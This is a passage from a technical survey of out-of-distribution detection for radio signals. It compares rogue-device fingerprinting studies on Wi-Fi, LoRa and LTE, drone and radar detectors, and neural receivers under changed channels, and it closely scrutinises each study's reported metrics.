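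Increasing the number of authorised devices helped one detector and hurt another. The one-vs-all design has a yes-or-no output for each authorised device and flags a signal when every output is no. Each output learns to reject all the other authorised devices, so adding devices gives it more examples of what to reject. With more than 20 authorised devices, its average accuracy on the training days was above 90%. An autoencoder was best with three authorised devices and got worse as more were added. Hanna and colleagues suggest that with more devices it learned to rebuild Wi-Fi signals in general, including those of rogue devices.

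With ten authorised devices, adding 50 known rogue devices to the training data raised the one-vs-all detector's accuracy to 98%. This accuracy weights authorised and rogue signals equally, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy fell to 80% on a day not in the training data, mainly because the detector rejected more of the authorised devices.

Good classification doesn't guarantee good detection. The largest one-vs-all network in the study, with 890,170 weights, was the best at identifying authorised devices, but some smaller networks were better at detecting rogue ones. The large network had a separate block of layers for each authorised device, and each block was large enough to memorise the other training devices instead of learning what was distinctive about its own.

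In *Open Set Recognition through Unsupervised and Class-Distance Learning*, Draganov, Brown and colleagues (2020) also trained their detector with known rogue devices. It receives a signal's features and the distance from those features to the centre of each authorised class. They trained it on 100 authorised Wi-Fi devices and up to 200 rogue ones, then tested it on 400 other rogue devices.

| Rogue devices in training | New rogue signals caught | False alarms | Authorised signals accepted and correctly named |
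|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.5% | 7.9% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 75.9% | 10.8% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 15.6% | 75.7% |
| 200 | 83.4% | 13.8% | 76.8% |

Going from 100 to 200 training devices improved the results in every column. The step from 20 to 50 is harder to judge because the detector caught more rogue signals but also raised more false alarms. A lower threshold can cause both changes even if the detector is no better at separating rogue signals from known ones.

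Draganov and colleagues had to stop the detector from influencing the features, because otherwise the network learned to recognise the particular rogue devices in the training set and little else. They also found that a detector trained on clean recordings tended to treat signals as authorised once added noise brought the SNR below about 30 dB. Training with noisy copies lowered that threshold to about 0 dB, below which a rogue device could still be accepted simply because its signal was weak.

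Collecting signals from hundreds of rogue devices is laborious. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi credit Karunaratne, Hanna and Cabric with proposing in 2021 to generate artificial outliers with a neural network instead. Training then requires no real rogue transmitters, but like outlier exposure, the method depends on realistic outliers.

### Tuning on withheld classes

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi avoid rogue signals altogether. Their detectors apply ReAct, VRA or PLF, the feature-shaping functions with one, three and seven adjustable values, and then compute the energy score. Those values normally come from a tuning set that contains unknown signals. SHOT, short for simulated hold-out tuning, makes such a set from the authorised devices:

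1. Choose some of the known classes at random and train a network without them.
2. Treat the withheld classes as unknown and the remaining ones as known.
3. Repeat this with other random choices, which gives several networks, each with its own simulated unknowns.
4. Search for the detector settings φ that give the highest average AUROC over all K networks.
5. Use those settings with the original network, which has learned every class.

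The fourth step maximises

(1/K) Σ_k AUROC_k(φ)

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. SHOT makes training longer but adds no computation when the detector is in operation.

The method assumes that withheld classes resemble the known ones because they come from the same recording campaign. A detector that can separate these similar unknowns should then also catch more distant ones. This may not hold, because detectors in the image benchmarks sometimes did worse on obviously different images than on similar ones.

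The settings also have to carry over from the smaller networks to the full one. Networks trained on four classes may produce features that differ in size or spread from those of a network trained on six, so a cutoff that suits the smaller networks may not suit the full one. This would matter less with hundreds of authorised devices.

### The POWDER experiment

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested SHOT on recordings from POWDER, an outdoor radio testbed in Salt Lake City. Four base stations transmitted 4G LTE signals to one fixed receiver on two days. They trained the network on three of the stations, and the fourth, called bes, was the unknown transmitter. Each combination of station and day counted as a separate class, so there were six known classes. For SHOT, they trained six networks, withholding two of these classes at a time.

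For comparison, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi also tuned each detector on real signals from bes, using one day for tuning and the other for testing. All values in the table are AUROCs.

| Detector | Day one, SHOT | Day one, tuned on bes | Day two, SHOT | Day two, tuned on bes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.931 | 0.876 | 0.497 | 0.534 |
| VRA | 0.950 | 0.866 | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| PLF | 0.932 | 0.450 | 0.758 | 0.757 |

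SHOT matched or beat tuning on the real unknown transmitter in four of the six comparisons and came close in the other two. PLF's results show the risk of tuning on a poor sample most clearly. After tuning on day-two signals from bes, PLF did worse than guessing on day-one signals from the same station. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi attribute this to PLF's seven settings fitting one day's data too closely.

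A further test combined both days. With SHOT, AUROC was 0.858 for ReAct, 0.907 for VRA and 0.902 for PLF. Like these methods, an autoencoder trained on the known signals needs no unknown ones, but it reached only 0.467.

The combined figures mostly reflect day one, which supplies five sixths of the unknown signals. The dataset has about 51,755 slices per station from the first day and 10,351 from the second. Averaging VRA's two results with those weights gives 0.908, almost exactly the reported value. If both days counted equally, VRA would average 0.823 and PLF 0.845, which reverses their order.

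FPR95 shows the same gap between the days. For VRA with SHOT, it was 13.2% on day one, 57.4% on day two and 37.1% on both together. If FPR95 were the share of unknown signals accepted, the combined figure should be the weighted average, about 21%. FPR95 is therefore probably defined by the other convention, as the share of known signals flagged as unknown. In that case, a threshold that catches 95% of the station's signals would flag 13% of known signals when set for day one and 57% when set for day two.

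A small sample of the real unknown signals would have worked about as well as SHOT. When Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned PLF on 0.1% of the slices from bes (about 62), taken from both days, its AUROC was 0.896. It was 0.918 with 1% of the slices and 0.935 with 30%. But these slices came from the same transmitter and days as the test data, and an engineer preparing for an unknown rogue device would not have any.

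The comparison with the autoencoder is less informative than the large gap suggests, because this autoencoder did worse than guessing. Hanna and colleagues got useful results from autoencoders when there were few authorised devices and the content of the preambles never changed. The experiment also has no result for the energy score without shaping, so we can't tell how much of the 0.907 comes from VRA and SHOT and how much from the energy score itself.

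Most importantly, the test has only one unknown transmitter, bes. Its 62,000 slices make the AUROC for bes precise, but they are little help in predicting how well the detector would work on other transmitters. If a detector works on a fraction q of all rogue devices, one success in one trial rules out only values of q below 5%, at 95% confidence. Fifteen successes in fifteen trials would rule out values below 82%. Repeating the test with each of the four stations as the unknown one would have given some idea of how much the results vary between transmitters.

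### Path or hardware

Each POWDER station transmits from its own site to a fixed receiver. The network can therefore tell the stations apart by their hardware, by the echoes along the signal path, or by both. An unknown station at a fourth site has both new hardware and a new path, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them the detector responded to.

Training on these labels even rewards the network for using something other than hardware. Each station's two days are separate classes, so the network has to learn to tell them apart. The hardware is the same on both days, apart from effects such as temperature, so changes in the channel are a more obvious way to distinguish them.

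This also affects SHOT. Only three of the 15 ways to withhold two of the six classes remove a station completely. In the other 12, the network still trains on recordings of the simulated unknown stations from the other day. The tuning then favors detectors that flag a familiar transmitter under different conditions. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want such signals flagged, but flagging them isn't evidence that a detector can recognize unknown hardware.

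VRA's AUROC for bes was 0.950 on one test day and 0.696 on the other, with the same transmitter, site and receiver. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the features of bes may have overlapped more with those of the known stations on day two. A manufacturing flaw should not change from one day to the next, so this difference also suggests that something else caused the overlap.

Sometimes path and hardware can't be separated even in principle. Suppose part of a transmitter's distortion is a filter g that acts equally on I and Q. The receiver gets h \* g \* x, so from a single recording we can't tell whether an unusual response comes from the filter g or from an echo in the path h. Other flaws are easier to attribute to the hardware, because an echo can't amplify Q more than I or compress only the strongest samples.

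Gritsenko and colleagues found some evidence that signal paths help detection. In one set of tests, they partly equalised the Wi-Fi signals, which means estimating the channel from a known sequence in each packet and undoing its effect. The average share of new devices detected fell from 74% to 60%. Accuracy on authorised devices, measured without a detector, stayed at 55% on average.

The drop may have occurred because the network had partly recognised new devices by their new paths, and equalisation removed that clue. But equalisation would also remove the filter g, which is part of the hardware fingerprint. Accuracy on authorised devices didn't change, which suggests that no large amount of hardware information was lost, but equalisation could have hidden such a loss by helping classification in other ways. Slice length doesn't explain the drop. One network used longer slices for the raw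 signals than for the equalised ones, but the other used 198 samples for both, and its average still fell from 73% to 58%.

A detector that reacts to the path can still be useful for security, since it may flag an attacker who transmits from the street when all the authorised devices are indoors. However, it may also reject an authorised device after someone moves it, and accept a rogue device that someone puts where it used to be. A direct test would swap an authorised and a rogue transmitter between two sites, which is hard with base stations but not with small devices. If the detector still flags the rogue device, it has learned something about the hardware.

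### LoRa devices in the same positions

Two later experiments with LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and similar devices, largely remove the difference in paths. Cai and colleagues used recordings of 45 devices of one model, 30 authorised and 15 rogue, at a fixed indoor position with a clear line of sight to the receiver. All the devices contain the same type of radio chip, so the detector can't succeed by recognising a different product.

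The method first uses a network to pick the most likely authorised device from a spectrogram of the signal. A second network, called a Siamese network, passes this spectrogram and the average spectrogram of that device through the same layers and measures the distance D between the results. If D exceeds a threshold, the system reports a rogue device.

For each training pair, the second network minimises

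(1 − a) D² + a · max(0, m − D²)

Here a is 0 if the two spectrograms come from the same device and 1 if they don't. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart until D² reaches the margin m. To create mismatched pairs, Cai and colleagues replace the first network's choice with a random authorised device half the time. Authorised devices thus stand in for rogue ones, as in SHOT.

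Comparing the signal with only one authorised device can help detect a rogue device whose features lie between those of authorised devices A and B. A method that considers all the authorised devices together may group the rogue device with them, whereas a comparison with A tests only whether the signal matches A.

The AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.968 for an earlier method on the same devices. The equal error rate, where the share of rogue signals accepted equals the share of authorised signals rejected, fell from 9.1% to 6.1%. A faster version that compared compressed features instead of whole spectrograms had an AUROC of only 0.914, probably because the first network had discarded details that help recognise rogue devices.

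Cai and colleagues also report a higher precision for the earlier method (0.963) than for the new one (0.864), but the two figures seem to be calculated with different signals as the positives. Rogue devices supplied 29.41% of the test signals. With that share, the new method's 0.864 is the expected precision if rogue signals are the positives, and the earlier method's 0.963 is the expected precision if authorised signals are. If rogue signals were the positives for both methods, the earlier method's precision would be about 0.82, lower than the new method's.

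The recordings had a high SNR, so Cai and colleagues added simulated noise to study weaker signals. Ma and colleagues recorded weak signals in a real room. Their ten authorised devices were five LoPy4 boards and five Mbed1261 boards. Their five rogue devices were one LoPy4, one Mbed1261 and one each of three other models. For training, the authorised devices transmitted from one metre away. For the test, Ma and colleagues placed each of the 15 devices in turn at the same four positions in and around a lecture theatre.

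They also designed the input to cancel the channel. In each narrow frequency band, the channel multiplies the signal's spectrum S by a factor H. Dividing the spectrum of one short time window by that of the window before it gives

(H · S_{t+1}) / (H · S_t) = S_{t+1} / S_t

This works if noise is low and the channel stays the same for the few microseconds between windows. The division also cancels a fixed filter in the transmitter, so the network has to rely on the rest of the fingerprint.

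Two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, turn these spectrograms into 2,048 features. An autoencoder then rebuilds the features, and a large reconstruction error marks the device as rogue. The autoencoder in the POWDER experiment instead rebuilt the I/Q samples. The table gives the AUROC for each rogue device at each position.

| Rogue device | 10–20 dB | 20–30 dB | 30–40 dB | Above 40 dB |
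|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoPy4 (an authorised model) | 0.581 | 0.735 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| Mbed1261 (an authorised model) | 0.557 | 0.725 | 0.812 | 0.985 |
| Mbed1272 | 0.696 | 0.840 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Seeeduino | 0.682 | 0.844 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Dragino | 0.701 | 0.915 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The last column is good evidence that a network can detect unknown hardware. The authorised and rogue devices transmitted from the same place, so differences in the signal path can't explain the result. For the three device models the network had never learned, it may have detected an unfamiliar product rather than an unfamiliar individual device. That can't explain the results for the LoPy4 and the Mbed1261, whose models it had learned and which were still easy to detect above 40 dB.

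At 10 to 20 dB, however, the detector was little better than guessing for those two devices. This fits the noise limit from the theory, since noise hides small hardware differences before large ones. Each SNR range also corresponds to one position, so differences in echoes between positions may have contributed.

Ma and colleagues say that a rogue device of an authorised model is harder to detect because its hardware resembles what the autoencoder has learned to rebuild. This is plausible but not certain, because they tested only one rogue device per model. When they instead added simulated noise to strong recordings, the Mbed1261 was the easiest of the five to detect at 10 dB, with an AUROC of 0.774.

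They compared the method with nearest neighbours, OpenMax and ELogitNorm (a variant of LogitNorm), all using features from the same type of network. The new method had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of device and position and tied for the highest in one more. At the two weaker positions, it came first only for the Dragino. Its advantage was its consistency across all 20 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.782 for nearest neighbours, 0.763 for OpenMax and 0.713 for ELogitNorm.

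ELogitNorm failed badly on the Mbed1261. Its AUROC for that device was 0.465 at the weakest position and fell to 0.152 at the strongest, which means a clearer signal made this rogue device look even more like an authorised one. ELogitNorm detected the Mbed1272 almost perfectly at the three stronger positions, so an operator who had tested only that device would have missed the failure.

### Why the results can't be ranked

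The studies report the following results, each under its own conditions.

| Study | Authorised devices | Rogue devices tested | Same positions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gritsenko and colleagues | 500 Wi-Fi | 549 | Not stated | 80% of rogue transmissions caught |
| Hanna and colleagues | 10 Wi-Fi | 63 | No | 98% accuracy on training days, 80% on another day |
| Draganov and colleagues | 100 Wi-Fi | 400 | Not stated | 81.5% caught with 15.6% false alarms |
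| Mondal and Sundaramoorthi | 3 LTE base stations | 1 | No | AUROC 0.907 with VRA |
| Cai and colleagues | 30 LoRa | 15 | Yes | AUROC 0.979 |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 LoRa | 5 | Yes | AUROC 0.557 to 1.000 |

The scores of 0.979 for the Siamese network and 0.907 for VRA do not show that the Siamese network is better, because the devices, distances, receivers and SNRs all differ. The detector of Ma and colleagues alone ranges from 0.557 to 1.000 depending on the rogue device and its location, a far larger difference than the one between the two methods.

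The studies also differ in how much signal they use for each decision. Gritsenko and colleagues combine the slices of a whole transmission, which averages about 14,000 samples for Wi-Fi. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi judge each 512-sample slice separately. They could probably improve their result by combining slices, without changing the detector.

Accuracy at a single threshold is especially hard to compare, because it depends on the mix of known and unknown devices in the test. Dinh, Bui and colleagues, in *Radio Frequency Fingerprinting-Based Device Identification Using Deep Metric Learning*, report 97.05% accuracy in telling known from unknown Bluetooth phones, after withholding three classes from training. They mention 33 devices but list 13, which matches their 1,950 recordings at 150 per device. They don't say whether the test contained a fifth of the unknown phones' recordings or all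 of them. If it contained a fifth of every phone's recordings, a system that accepted everything as known would score 77%. If it contained all the recordings of the three unknown phones and a fifth of the rest, the same system would score 40%.

Even a comparison on the same recordings can mislead if it splits the devices into authorised and rogue in only one way. Cai and colleagues always treat devices 1 to 30 as authorised and 31 to 45 as rogue, and the two best methods differ by 0.011 in AUROC. A different choice of 15 rogue devices might reverse the ranking of these two methods. Repeating the comparison over many random splits, as Hanna and colleagues do with ten, would show whether the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between splits.

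## Experiments with drone and radar signals

A drone usually exchanges radio signals with its operator, so a receiver on the ground can identify it without seeing it. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OFDM video link and a control link that hops between frequencies. Drone models differ in bandwidth, burst length and the gaps between bursts. Manufacturers choose these properties, so they usually differ much more than hardware fingerprints do.

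A closed-set classifier may label an unknown drone as an authorised one and let it through, or label a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal as a drone and cause an unnecessary response. An OOD detector can withhold both labels, but its flag doesn't show whether the unfamiliar signal came from a drone, since a new type of Wi-Fi router might also trigger it. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 864 false alarms a day in a receiver that checks consecutive 100-millisecond recordings.

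In *Autoencoder based framework for drone RF signal classification and novelty detection*, Basak, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) presented DE-FEND, which both classifies known drone signals and detects new ones. Two January 2026 studies from Xidian University in China draw more on knowledge of what drone signals look like.

### Weighting the informative parts of a spectrogram

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminability-Driven Spatial-Channel Selection with Gradient Norm for Drone Signal OOD Detection*, turn each recording into a spectrogram. A small image network, MobileNetV2, converts it into a 7 × 7 grid with 1,280 features, or channels, in each cell. Their method gives more weight to cells where the known drones differ. For each cell, it averages the features over all channels and over each class's training examples, which leaves one number per class. The weight is proportional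 to

(1 − α)V − αS

where V is the variance of these numbers between classes and S is their average cosine similarity. A second step weights the channels in the same way. An unfamiliar signal should lack the patterns that the weights emphasise and therefore get a less familiar energy score.

In the formula as published, S is the same for practically every cell. Cosine similarity compares directions, so any two positive numbers have a similarity of 1, and MobileNetV2's final features are never negative. The best value of α was only 0.1, so the variance would have most of the influence even if S varied.

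The method also uses a gradient norm, which should show how sensitive the top logit z_k is to small changes in the averaged features g:

G = ‖∂z_k / ∂g‖

With N standing for rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the final score is

S_fused = λ N(−S_energy) − (1 − λ) N(G)

The minus sign in front of S_energy makes the first term high for familiar signals, so a high S_fused means a familiar signal. The detector flags signals that score below a threshold.

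The last layer of Feng and colleagues' classifier is linear, so the gradient used to compute G is the weight vector of the top class. Every signal assigned to the same drone therefore gets the same G, however stable its prediction is, and with 15 known classes G can take at most 15 values. This conflicts with their argument that unfamiliar signals near a decision boundary get unstable predictions and therefore a large G. G acts as a fixed penalty for each class, which helps only if unknown signals tend to be assigned to classes with large weights. The chosen λ of 0.2 gives this penalty four times the weight of the energy score. The code may compute something different from the published formula.

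Feng and colleagues tested the method on DroneRFa, a set of recordings of 15 drone types and background signals, with noise added to give SNRs from −15 to 15 dB. They treated five drone types in turn as unknown. The method's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.946 for weighting both cells and channels without G, 0.924 for channel weighting alone, 0.918 for softmax and 0.832 for a variational autoencoder.

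These comparisons leave out the energy score on unweighted features, which would show how much the weighting contributes. The test signals also probably influenced the choice of λ, because Feng and colleagues reserved all unknown signals for the test set but chose λ by its effect on detection. According to Li and colleagues' key to the dataset, the five unknown types and the known ones all use equipment from one manufacturer, DJI, so the result doesn't show how the method handles other makers' drones.

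### Searching for Zadoff–Chu sequences

Li and colleagues add a cue from the communication protocol. Many DJI drones regularly transmit Zadoff–Chu sequences, fixed patterns that help a receiver synchronise and estimate the channel. A sequence of length V with root r is

z_r(v) = exp(−jπ r v(v + 1) / V),  v = 0, 1, …, V − 1

Every value in the sequence has the same amplitude, and only the phase changes. The detector generates its own copy of the sequence, slides it along the received signal and measures the correlation at each position. The correlation peaks where the signal contains the same sequence and stays low where it contains one with a different root.

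For a prime length of 601, for example, a perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and a sequence with another root gives 1/√601, or about 0.04. Noise alone typically gives about 0.04 too. At an SNR of −10 dB, a matching sequence still gives about 0.30 because its 601 values add up while the noise largely cancels, though the same signal may be hard to see in a spectrogram.

Li and colleagues correlate each DroneRFa recording with nine stored sequences, then feed the largest values into one branch of a network and the spectrogram into the other. Attention layers combine the two branches by learning how much each part of one input should influence the processing of the other. The network then weights cells and channels by how much they differ between classes, and the softmax probability is the detection score.

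The unknown drone in the main test was a home-built aircraft with DJI communication modules. The figures are averages over SNRs from −15 to 15 dB.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy for the unknown drone |
|---|---|---|
| I/Q samples | 66.8% | 13.6% |
| Zadoff–Chu correlations | 80.1% | 22.6% |
| Spectrogram | 88.7% | 42.9% |
| Correlations and spectrogram, simply joined | 92.1% | 53.0% |
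| Fused, with reconstruction error | 93.2% | 59.7% |
| Fused, with channel weights | 94.4% | 70.6% |
| Fused, with cell weights | 95.0% | 73.3% |
| Fused, with both kinds of weights | 96.2% | 78.8% |

Li and colleagues report a gain of at least 7.5% in detection over existing algorithms. This gain is relative. The absolute difference from the runner-up, a reduced version of their own system, is 5.5 percentage points.

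Detection accuracy appears to mean the share of the unknown drone's signals that the system flags, since some values are as low as 13.6%. If so, the full system failed to flag about 21% of them. The study gives no matching false-alarm rate, so some methods might score higher partly because they use a stricter threshold.

### What the protocol cue adds and what it misses

Zadoff–Chu correlations were much better at identifying known drones than at detecting the unknown one. The unknown drone was home-built with DJI modules, so it may well transmit a sequence that a known model also uses, which would explain the difference. Li and colleagues note that several drone types can share the less common roots, so a matching peak doesn't prove that the drone is a known model.

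A missing peak is also ambiguous, because Wi-Fi usually produces no match and a drone may not either. Some drones never use these sequences, others don't send them in every frame, and a drone with a new root doesn't strongly match the stored ones. A peak is most useful as evidence that a weak signal comes from a particular family of drones. A detector without protocol knowledge would have to learn this connection from examples.

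Combining the Zadoff–Chu correlations with the spectrogram raised detection from 42.9% to 53.0%, which is the clearest estimate of how much the correlations help. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the fusion and weighting. Li and colleagues didn't test the final weighting on spectrograms alone, so the correlations' contribution to the full system is unknown. Feng and colleagues report higher scores without these correlations, but the two sets of scores can't be compared directly because they use different measures.

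For drones without the sequences, the system loses the cue that works best in noise and has to rely on spectrograms. On RFUAV, a dataset that includes drones from several other manufacturers, its lowest average detection accuracy for such drones was 81.9%. This is slightly higher than for the home-built drone with DJI modules, perhaps because a different maker's protocol looks more unusual in a spectrogram.

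General detectors do not depend on one family of protocols. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) train a network to form compact classes and measure an input's Mahalanobis distance to each one. Each class has its own covariance matrix and its own threshold, set three standard deviations above the class's average distance. They used recordings of 24 drone types, 18 known and 6 unknown, and report that the detector separated out the unknown drones. However, they give no AUROC and tested only one split.

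The system also groups rejected signals into possible new classes. On average, 92% of the signals in a group came from its most common drone type, although the system split two types across several groups. One of these drones had been hovering, recording and navigating, and each mode produced different signals. The system keeps a group only if the share from its most common type exceeds a minimum, but measuring that share requires the true labels, which nobody has when an unknown drone appears. An operator would have to label the signals or use another test.

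Once the groups have labels, the classifier can learn them. Training on the new drones alone reduced accuracy on the old ones to 0%. Keeping five examples of each old drone, 90 in total, restored that accuracy to 100%, with 98.1% accuracy on the new drones. Keeping a few old examples can therefore prevent forgetting, at least when the old drones' signals don't change.

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes another general detector, Open-RFNet, which adapts OpenMax to 25 drone types. Its accuracy was 95.12% in the closed-set test and 96.08% in the open-set test. Open-set accuracy can be higher because unknown signals may be easier to reject than known drones are to identify, so the small gap doesn't show that the detector can reject unknown signals without losing accuracy on known drones.

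### Individual drones of the same model

In the December 2025 preprint *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference*, Long, Zhou and colleagues try to recognise individual aircraft, whereas the detectors above look for unfamiliar drone types. They recorded ten DJI Phantom 4 RTK drones, which all use the same protocol. Any Zadoff–Chu sequence would therefore be the same for authorised and rogue drones, so the detector has to rely on hardware flaws to tell them apart.

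The method gives each known drone a vector c_k that the network adjusts during training. One part of the loss pulls a signal's features z towards the right vector and pushes them away from the others. The energy score uses the cosine distances D, equal to one minus the cosine similarity:

E(z) = −(1/T) log Σ_k exp(−T D(z, c_k))

This energy is close to the distance to the nearest vector. With T = 10 and four known drones, distances of 0.05, 1, 1 and 1 give an energy of 0.05, while distances of 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 1 give 0.47. A second term in the loss pulls the energies of known signals towards a low target. The detector flags a signal if its energy exceeds μ + βσ, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the energy for known signals.

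With four known and six unknown drones at 0 dB, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.964 for its method, compared with 0.933 for the closest competitor, a drone detector named S3R, and 0.878 for OpenMax. The differences were much smaller with only one unknown drone, where the methods scored 0.982, 0.975 and 0.968 respectively.

The preprint sets β to 0.2. If known signals had Gaussian energies, this threshold would reject 42% of them, but the classifier accepted and correctly named 92.5%. So either the energies have a very uneven distribution, or the running estimates differ from the values in the test. Either way, the threshold doesn't provide the Gaussian confidence level that Long and colleagues use to justify it.

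The peer-reviewed journal version of *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification*, published in January 2026, describes a different way of preparing the data from the preprint. In the preprint, Long and colleagues reduce 10 milliseconds of signal, about 300,000 samples, to 4,096 samples. Ordinary downsampling by that much would discard most of a signal 10 MHz wide. In the journal version, they use 4,096 consecutive samples and report an AUROC of 0.966.

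The journal version reports that the system rejected 98.8% of unknown signals and correctly named 94% of known ones. However, it wrongly rejected about 22% of the signals from one authorised drone. If the four known drones contributed equal numbers of signals, this drone accounts for 5.5 of the 6 percentage points of error on known signals, so its operator would face frequent false alarms while the operators of the other three would face almost none.

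Long and colleagues recorded each drone in four sessions and had all of them send the same stored images, so the network couldn't use the content to tell the drones apart. But they don't describe testing on a session left out of training, so recording conditions that differed between drones could still have helped the network.

### Short-range radar

Radar detectors have a related problem with echoes from people and objects. *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) gives the example of a radar that monitors a toilet cabin for falls. If a robot vacuum cleaner enters, a classifier trained only on people must label its movement as normal or abnormal human activity.

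Their 60 GHz radar sends chirps whose frequency rises steadily. The difference in frequency between the outgoing chirp and its echo gives the distance, and changes from one chirp to the next give the speed. The result is a 64 × 64 image of distance and speed. Kahya and colleagues cut it into four patches and trained an autoencoder to rebuild patches from images of a walking person. They tested the reconstruction error and a score computed from the codes of the four patches:

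S_code = log Σ_j exp(Σ_t z_t(j))

Here z_t(j) is the j-th number in the code for patch t. This score needs only the encoder, which takes up 641 kB and could fit on a small device.

The unknown objects included a fan, a toy car, swinging laundry and a robot vacuum cleaner. The code score reached an AUROC of 0.907 and the patch reconstruction error reached 0.888. An autoencoder that rebuilt the whole image reached 0.754. The best competing detector reached 0.899, and it had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the code score when unknown objects were treated as the positives.

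All the test rooms were new to the network, so this split tests changed surroundings better than a random one would. But the same four people appeared in training and testing. The 12,000 images of unknown objects come from only about ten minutes of radar data, so they vary far less than 12,000 independent images would.

The same group later extended the approach to several known classes, human presence and human activities, according to the references in *FARE* (2025). *FOOD* (2024), which is unrelated to Liu's detector of the same name, and *FARE* combine radar-based face recognition with OOD detection. Such an authentication system has to reject people who aren't enrolled, which is harder than distinguishing a person from a fan.

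### Recordings, added noise and live signals

Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026), in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, use one classifier for both drones and radar waveforms. It first separates drones from ground transmitters, then identifies the type. Their OOD detector fits Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as several overlapping clouds, to the features and the logits. The drone signals are recordings but the ground signals are simulated, so the network could succeed at the first step by distinguishing recordings from simulations.

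In a live test, one software-defined radio transmitted to another that ran the trained networks. The test shows that the classifier can run on a receiver, but the transmitter wasn't a drone in flight.

| Study | Signals | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | City recordings with added noise | No |
| Li and colleagues | City recordings with added noise | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Recordings of 24 drone types | No |
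| Long and colleagues | Indoor recordings of ten drones | No |
| Al-Jarrah and Alsusa | Drone recordings and simulated ground signals | Between two software-defined radios |
| Kahya and colleagues | Radar recordings in ten rooms | No |

None of these studies reports a field trial in which the detector monitored an airspace for unknown drones. The two Xidian studies describe their results as simulations because they added noise to recordings on a computer. Added noise only partly simulates distance. When a drone flies away, its signal weakens but the signal from a nearby Wi-Fi router does not. Adding white noise to a recording masks both signals without changing the ratio between them.

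Li and colleagues also tested recordings without a clear line of sight, where the drone signals were on average 20 dB weaker. Their combined identification measure was 73.3% in these recordings and 28% higher with a clear line of sight. They consider this result acceptable for a drone that is only briefly out of sight, but an intruding drone could stay behind buildings for most of its flight.

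## Known signals under changed channels and hardware

An authorised drone that flies behind a building is still the same drone, but its signal now reaches the receiver by reflection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* describes this kind of change, called covariate shift, as a bigger obstacle for wireless networks than new classes. It also raises the question of whether a detector should flag such signals at all.

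### How much accuracy falls

*VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) cites earlier experiments, including *Exposing the Fingerprint* (Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues, 2020), in which fingerprinting accuracy dropped drastically when the channel differed from the one in training. It also cites work in which a modulation classifier lost accuracy on a new channel. Detectors also perform worse under changed conditions, as the results of Hanna and colleagues on a new day and the two days of POWDER recordings showed.

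The most detailed measurements here come from neural receivers, which, unlike classifiers, estimate the transmitted bits directly from the received signal, giving each bit a probability of being 1. They are convenient to test because the true bits are known in simulation and a traditional receiver can process the same signal for comparison.

Soltani and colleagues tested Nokia Bell Labs' DeepRx, a 5G receiver with 672,000 weights. They trained it on a narrow range of simulated conditions, then changed one condition at a time and compared its bit error rate (the share of bits it gets wrong) with a traditional receiver's. Profiles A to E in the table are standard channel models, and delay spread measures how far apart in time the echoes arrive.

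| Training conditions | DeepRx better | DeepRx worse |
|---|---|---|
| Profile A (no line of sight) | A, B, C, D, E | none |
| Profile D (line of sight) | D, E | A, B, C |
| 18 to 20 m/s | 1, 16 and 17 m/s | none |
| 0 to 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 and 20 m/s |
| Delay spread of 400 to 500 ns | 10, 50 and 80 ns | none |
| Delay spread of 10 to 80 ns | 100 and 200 ns | 400 ns |

DeepRx still worked when it was trained on hard conditions and tested on easy ones, but not when it was trained on easy conditions and tested on hard ones. A rough calculation for delay spread suggests why. If an echo arrives τ seconds after the direct signal, its phase relative to that signal changes by 360° × B × τ across a band B hertz wide. The simulated signals were about 1.08 MHz wide, so the change is 31° for a delay of 80 ns and 156° for 400 ns. A fifth of the band at 400 ns therefore resembles the whole band at 80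 ns. A network trained on the harder channel has already processed pieces that look like the easier one, but a network trained on the easier channel hasn't seen the larger phase changes of the harder one.

The losses also depend on signal strength, which Soltani and colleagues measure as energy per bit divided by noise density, a quantity closely related to SNR. They test every 2 dB from 0 to 20 dB. When DeepRx was trained on profile D and tested on the profiles without a line of sight, it did worse than the traditional receiver only above about 12 dB. At 14 dB it made 2.6 more errors per 1,000 bits. When it was trained on speeds up to 2 m/s and tested at 20 m/s, it did worse above about 4 dB and made 14 more errors per 1,000 bits at 6 dB. Both error figures come from just above the level where DeepRx starts to do worse, so they probably understate the loss for strong signals.

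### Unfamiliar signals and wrong answers

Replacing a receiver can cause a similar problem without any change in the channel. The earlier classifier uses the gain difference between I and Q to tell device A (1%) from device B (3%), with the boundary at 2%. If the operator installs a new receiver that amplifies Q by another 2%, A measures about 3% and B about 5%, ignoring phase rotation.

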